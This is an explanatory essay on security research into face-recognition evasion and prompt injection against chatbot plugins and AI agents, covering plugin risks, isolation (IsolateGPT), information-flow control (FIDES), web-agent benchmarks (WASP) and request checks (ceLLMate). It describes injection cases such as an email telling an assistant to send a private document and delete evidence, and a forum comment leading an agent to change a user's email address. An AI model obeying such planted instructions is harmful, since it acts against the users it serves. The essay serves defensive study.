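They did not test FoggySight, but most of the objection still applies. A decoy is a picture of a volunteer, and a model that isn't fooled will group it with the volunteer's other photos, so it hides nobody. FoggySight has one advantage over Fawkes, since volunteers can keep posting new decoys designed for newer models. But the company can ignore new photos and search only those posted before the first protection tools came out. Adults' faces change slowly enough for old photos to remain useful for years, so the cutoff would mainly help people who had no photos online before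 then.

The FoggySight team had doubted that search companies would adopt models that resist adversarial examples, because such models tend to be less accurate on ordinary photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running their most accurate model first and using the resistant one only when the first had low confidence in its result. The combined system was at least as accurate on ordinary photos as the most accurate model alone.

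Waiting for a better model is less obviously useful against adversarial shortcuts, because the marks are not designed for any particular model. The greater threat is that someone will remove them. The Washington team found that the patches of light and shade stopped working when the pictures were heavily varied during training. The team suggested making the patches stronger, which also makes them easier to see. The bright pixels still worked under the same conditions, but they are in the same place in every picture of a category, so someone who knew about them could probably find them and paint over them. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) automated something similar, using its own marks. A colored dot cut a model's accuracy from 75% to 28.5%, and a second network that learned to erase such marks restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

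Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need laws against invasive face recognition more than they need better tools. They also pointed out that someone who changes their appearance in front of the camera has an advantage, because the company has to commit to a model first and the person can then adapt to it. The traveler with the makeup therefore has a better technical chance than the person who alters photos before posting them, but the traveler is also the one who could be committing a crime under a broad reading of the CFAA.

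## How has the approach been applied to language-model applications and agents?

In 2023 the Washington lab turned to chatbots that can use other companies' software. A chatbot that reads email, searches the web and books flights has a larger attack surface than one that only answers one person's questions, because it takes in text from strangers and can act on it.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and any outside content as one run of text, and has no reliable way to tell which words come from someone it should obey. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page about growing tomatoes, and the page's author has added a line telling AI systems to finish with a joke about penguins. The summary ends with a penguin joke. An attacker could use the same method to ask for the user's private email. The control units in the 2009 Impala had a similar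 problem, because messages on the CAN bus did not identify their sender.

The idea came from outside the University of Washington. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) credits Greshake and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that instructions hidden in retrieved material could override the original ones. The Washington lab contributed by asking who might attack whom in such a system, and then redesigning it.

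### Users, plugins and the platform

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services, for example to look up current flights. That June and July, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store, and a few later ones, for *LLM Platform Security* (2023). Kohno and Roesner were at the University of Washington, while Iqbal, the first author, was at Washington University in St. Louis, a separate institution.

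A plugin's developer described what the plugin did in ordinary language, with one description for people and another for the model. When a user switched the plugin on, the platform added the second description to the model's input. The model used that description to decide when to call the plugin, then sent a request to the developer's server.

The researchers assumed that users, plugins and the platform could not trust each other, and worked out what each could do to the others. For example, a plugin might steal a user's data, the platform might copy a plugin's data, or a user might flood a plugin with requests. The researchers listed sixteen goals an attacker might have, with possible methods for each.

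They then downloaded the plugins' descriptions and technical specifications and read them for signs of each attack. They installed and tested any plugin that looked capable of one. They revised the list whenever they found a new attack or learned that one they had imagined would not work. The table shows the goals for which they found the most plugins with a risky capability, along with two other goals.

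| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| Plugin and user | Collect the user's data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account on another service | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's computer | 2 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the chatbot session | 6 |
| Two plugins | Capture every request on a topic | 14 |
| Two plugins | Capture requests meant for the other plugin | 12 |

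One plugin for managing servers asked users for their password or private key. Another turned conversations into PDF files, which required sending the conversations, including any passwords in them, to its developer. Its privacy policy said the plugin collected no personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its specification to keep such information out.

AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language. When AMZPRO was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English and continued in English for the rest of the session. The plugin from Expedia, a travel company, included an instruction for ChatGPT to use it for any user's travel questions. When the researchers installed it alongside two competing plugins, ChatGPT sent their travel questions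 to Expedia without asking which service they preferred.

None of this shows that the developers meant harm. AMZPRO's instruction may have been careless, and Expedia's looks like salesmanship. The researchers counted plugins that *could* misbehave, so the study doesn't measure how often plugins abused anyone. It provides much stronger evidence that one plugin's description could change how the chatbot behaved outside that plugin. The researchers decided against publishing a malicious plugin of their own to test OpenAI's review process, because it might have hurt real users.

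The researchers told OpenAI before they published. OpenAI thanked them but said the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk. At least one plugin company had also reported a problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not. Like several of the flaws in the car, the difficulty was at the boundary between two organizations' products.

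### Keeping the apps apart

Iqbal and colleagues recommended running each plugin separately, as modern browsers do with websites, and letting plugins exchange information only through a defined channel. Wu, Roesner and colleagues built a prototype of this design in *IsolateGPT* (2024). Three of the five authors, including Wu, were at Washington University in St. Louis, and the other two were Roesner and Kohno.

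Their attacker can put a malicious app in the store or send malicious material to a legitimate app, for example in an email. They assume that nobody has tampered with the language model or the system that runs it, though prompt injection can still manipulate the model.

A user might ask the assistant to email a colleague a report from an online drive. In an ordinary system, one model reads the descriptions of the email and drive apps and everything they return. IsolateGPT handles the request in six steps.

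1. The request goes to the *hub*, the trusted center of the system. An ordinary program with no language model in it handles all the messages there.
2. A language model in the hub plans which apps the job needs. The hub then passes the request to the email app, with any stored data that the user agrees to share.
3. The email app runs in its own compartment, called a *spoke*, with its own copy of the language model and its own memory. It knows what kinds of help the system supports, but not which other apps the user has installed.
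4. The spoke works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for that kind of help. The hub sends back the format for the request and for the answer.
5. The spoke fills in the request. If the user approves, the hub passes it to the drive app's spoke, and the file comes back the same way, again with the user's approval.
6. The email app attaches the file. The system asks the user once more before sending, because sending an email is irreversible.

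The program in the hub matters because it follows fixed rules that instructions in a message cannot change. It drops any message in the wrong format. A spoke could check a date or a number automatically, but free text could still contain an injected instruction, so the user has to look at it.

The hub compares each request with the plan it made before any app read outside material. For example, if the user asked only for a summary of today's email and the email app requests a file from the drive, that request is not in the plan, so the permission box shows a warning.

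### What isolation stopped and what it cost

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. They took most of the attacks from an existing benchmark and added 544 that tried to steal data stored in the system.

Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, and many of the rest failed because GPT-4 detected them. With isolation, an attack could succeed only if the user approved a request. A permission box appeared in 7.6% of the attacks (about 121) and always included a warning.

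How many attacks would get through then depends on the user. Somebody who approved everything would let through at most 7.6%. If people ignored one warning in four, the figure would be at most

0.25 × 7.6% = 1.9%.

The researchers did not test how real people respond to the warnings, which is a serious gap. People who see many permission boxes tend to stop reading them, a risk the researchers acknowledged. They let users save some permissions to reduce the number of boxes, but each saved permission removes a chance to notice an attack.

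The IsolateGPT paper also includes four examples that show how isolation works. In one, a malicious ride-hailing app told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare. The attack worked when the apps shared a model but failed when each had its own, because the instruction never left the malicious app's isolated environment. In another, an email told the assistant to send the attacker a private document and then delete the evidence. IsolateGPT asked the user before the email app could get anything from the drive.

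The other two examples had no attacker. In one, a user gave a medical app details of heart surgery and later booked a flight. The system without isolation passed the medical details to the travel app, while IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. The user refused, and then had to type in the details the travel app did need. In the last example, a fiction-writing app and a symptom checker gave the shared model conflicting instructions, so a user who reported fatigue and pain got an answer that was partly a story.

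In Wu and colleagues' tests of ordinary tasks involving apps, isolation did not reduce the number of correct answers, but it did take longer. They emphasize that the extra time was under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests, but the average depended heavily on the kind of request.

| Kind of request | Requests | Without isolation | With isolation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
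| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps, working separately | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps, exchanging data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

More than half of the requests used one app or none, so there were no apps to isolate from each other. When a request used several apps, isolation roughly doubled the time it took. These times don't include how long a person would spend reading permission prompts, because the system approved every permission automatically in these tests. In a sample of requests, running with isolation cost 1.85 times as much as running without it. The researchers expected faster and cheaper models to make the added time and cost easier to accept, and they had not yet tried to speed up the prototype.

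IsolateGPT does not protect an app from malicious content in the data it processes, so an email can still take control of the email app and everything in its spoke. The hub's decisions are also reliable only if someone has vetted the app descriptions, and the plugin study found descriptions in OpenAI's own store that changed the chatbot's behavior.

### Tracking where information came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, another group's design that also relies on the structure of the system. FIDES labels data instead of isolating apps. A label might record that some text came from an untrusted source, and FIDES carries the labels along as the agent reads messages and uses tools. Before the agent takes a consequential action, a separate part of the system checks the labels against a security policy.

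An agent might read an email from a stranger and then propose to send a file to an address in it. A policy could forbid sending files in response to untrusted text. In principle, this would stop attacks that stay inside the email app, which IsolateGPT does not try to stop, without relying on a tired user to notice the problem.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks could succeed again when the researchers switched off the policy checks, so the protection came from the checks rather than the model's judgment. With the checks on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner.

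Someone has to write suitable policies. A rule against acting on anything a stranger writes would stop the attack above, but it would also stop the assistant from accepting a stranger's invitation to lunch. With IsolateGPT, the user makes such decisions as they arise, whereas FIDES relies on policies written in advance.

### Agents on the web

Ivan Evtimov, who had worked on the stop-sign stickers as a student at Washington, was at Meta by 2025, studying agents that click and type on websites. *Harness Matters* (2026) argues that the main practical risks to such agents are prompt injection and deceptive page design, because attacks that use subtly altered pictures are tailored to particular models and do not carry over well between agents.

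WASP is a set of tests for prompt injection against web agents, and its threat model is close to the reasoning in the stop-sign study. Evtimov and colleagues objected that many earlier tests gave the attacker control of a whole website, because somebody who controls a shop's checkout page can already collect credit card numbers without hijacking an agent. The stop-sign team had made the same objection to assuming that an attacker can edit images inside a car's computer.

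The attacker in WASP is an ordinary user of a site who can post and comment but can't change the page's layout or see inside the agent. The tests run on private copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and a forum like Reddit. There are 21 goals for the attacker, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the account. Each goal comes with two innocent tasks for the agent and two ways of writing the injection:

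21 × 2 × 2 = 84 tests.

Evtimov and colleagues separately recorded whether the injection diverted the agent from its task and whether the agent then achieved the attacker's goal. The results varied with the model, the software around it and the defense.

| Model | Defense | Diverted | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the page as text | None | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading the page as text | Warning in its instructions | 16.7% | 0% |
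| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Warning in its instructions | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | Training to give web pages the lowest priority | 85.7% | 16.7% |

In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to upvote a post. A comment claimed that the upvote button had moved and gave a link, which led to the account settings. The agent followed further instructions in the web address and changed the user's email address.

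Most diverted agents failed to finish the attacker's task because they clicked the wrong thing, got confused or went back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence" and warned that attacks might become more effective as agents improved. The o1 results fit that warning, but o1 also ran with different software and a different defense, so the table alone isn't enough to show that its greater ability was the cause.

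These models all date from early 2025 or before. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested six leading models, including the newer GPT-5, and found that prompt injection worked in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. The most recent results are worse: *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average compromise rates above 90% for attacks that adapt to the agent, and pages that compromised one agent also compromised others.

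Each benchmark uses different attacks and tasks, so these percentages don't form a trend. The high figure for adaptive attacks is still a good reason not to trust a defense tested only against fixed ones. WASP's injections follow a few handwritten templates, which a model could learn to ignore without becoming much safer.

### Checking the request instead of the click

Earlence Fernandes, who also worked on the stop-sign study, now leads related work at the University of California San Diego. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) put the defense in the browser, reasoning that adaptive attackers always seem to break defenses that depend on a model.

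IsolateGPT's isolation between apps helps less here, since a web agent can use a single app, the browser, to reach every account the user is logged in to. Restricting what the agent may click is also difficult, because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. When the researchers blocked an agent from going directly to a site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

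An action on a website takes effect only when the browser sends a request to the site's server. The request to place an order, for example, has a recognizable form however the agent reached the button. CeLLMate therefore checks requests. The website publishes a list that matches its requests to actions, such as "view cart" or "place order", and rules that users can choose from.

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker from Amazon for up to $50. A language model sees only that request and the list of rules, and selects the rules the task needs. The user confirms them before the agent visits any pages, so an injected instruction cannot influence the choice. The browser then blocks any order over $50. An agent could get around a simple version of this rule by placing two orders for $49, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders.

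CeLLMate blocked WASP's attacks and made the agent 7.25% to 15% slower. The models the team tested chose and filled in the rules correctly more than 94% of the time.

The design depends on websites providing lists that cover their functions. The team wrote one by hand for part of GitLab, covering 51 functions. If a site's list leaves something out, the agent is no safer there than before. Meng and colleagues expect companies to write the lists to protect their customers, but carmakers had a similar reason to secure their cars and were slow to do it.

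CeLLMate also does not account for why the agent makes a request. A fake review could persuade the agent to buy a bad coffee maker for $45, and the rules would allow the purchase. FIDES tracks that kind of influence, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Instructions on a sign

Iqbal and colleagues predicted in 2023 that language models would run other kinds of systems, including robots, and that untrusted material would then have physical effects. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that a written command on a sign can redirect some robots and vehicles run by vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. The Drive's article on hijacking self-driving AI covered such signs.

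A written command can work because the model reads it correctly, whereas the stickers on the stop sign worked by causing a classifier to misread the sign. The attacker needs only a printer and some trial and error, but passers-by can read the command too.

Defenses for software agents are hard to apply to self-driving cars. An assistant can treat everything in an email as information and take instructions only from its user, but a car has to obey some signs put up by strangers, such as detour signs. Its designers therefore need a way to tell whether a sign has authority. A separate limit on speed or braking could still prevent some of the harm, regardless of what the model reads.

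### Is there still time to look first?

Kohno's checklist favors technology that is young enough to be fixed before harm occurs. The researchers had time to study cars, since they could buy one, take it apart and expect the next one to be much the same.

The researchers began the plugin study about three months after plugins launched and published it about three months later, which is fast by academic standards. Even so, OpenAI soon replaced plugins with a similar feature called Actions. IsolateGPT first appeared a year after plugins did and was presented at a conference in 2025.

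Personal agents reached the public faster still. OpenAI unveiled its agents, called Dots, on September 29, 2026 (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). On December 2, about nine weeks later, Dots opened to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's December article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's October report on Meta's AI strategy. Both products can reach a user's email, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

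Outside researchers can't carry out a study like the one on the Impala in nine weeks. They also can't take these agents apart, because the agents run on the companies' computers and the companies can change them at any time. Insiders can examine a product earlier, and the company can still hold it back, but outsiders have to rely on the company's judgment. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) noted, for example, that OpenAI had delayed a new model over safety concerns less than a day before it unveiled Dots, which ran on an older model.

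Researchers can still study a kind of technology early, even if they can't study every product early. They had demonstrated prompt injection and published designs for containing it well before Dots and Muse existed, so the companies had the warning in time. It is harder for outsiders to see how the companies act on it. For instance, TechSpot reported that each Dot gets its own cloud computer, which should help keep an agent's mistakes off the user's laptop. A separate computer would not by itself stop an instruction in the user's email from leading to a purchase through another connected account.

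A company can update every copy of an agent in a day, whereas GM took about five years to repair the Impala and some patients had to visit a clinic for a safer pacemaker. A flaw found after an agent's release may therefore do less damage, provided the company accepts that it is a flaw and knows how to fix it. OpenAI did not accept the plugin findings as a security risk to its platform, and nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions from strangers.
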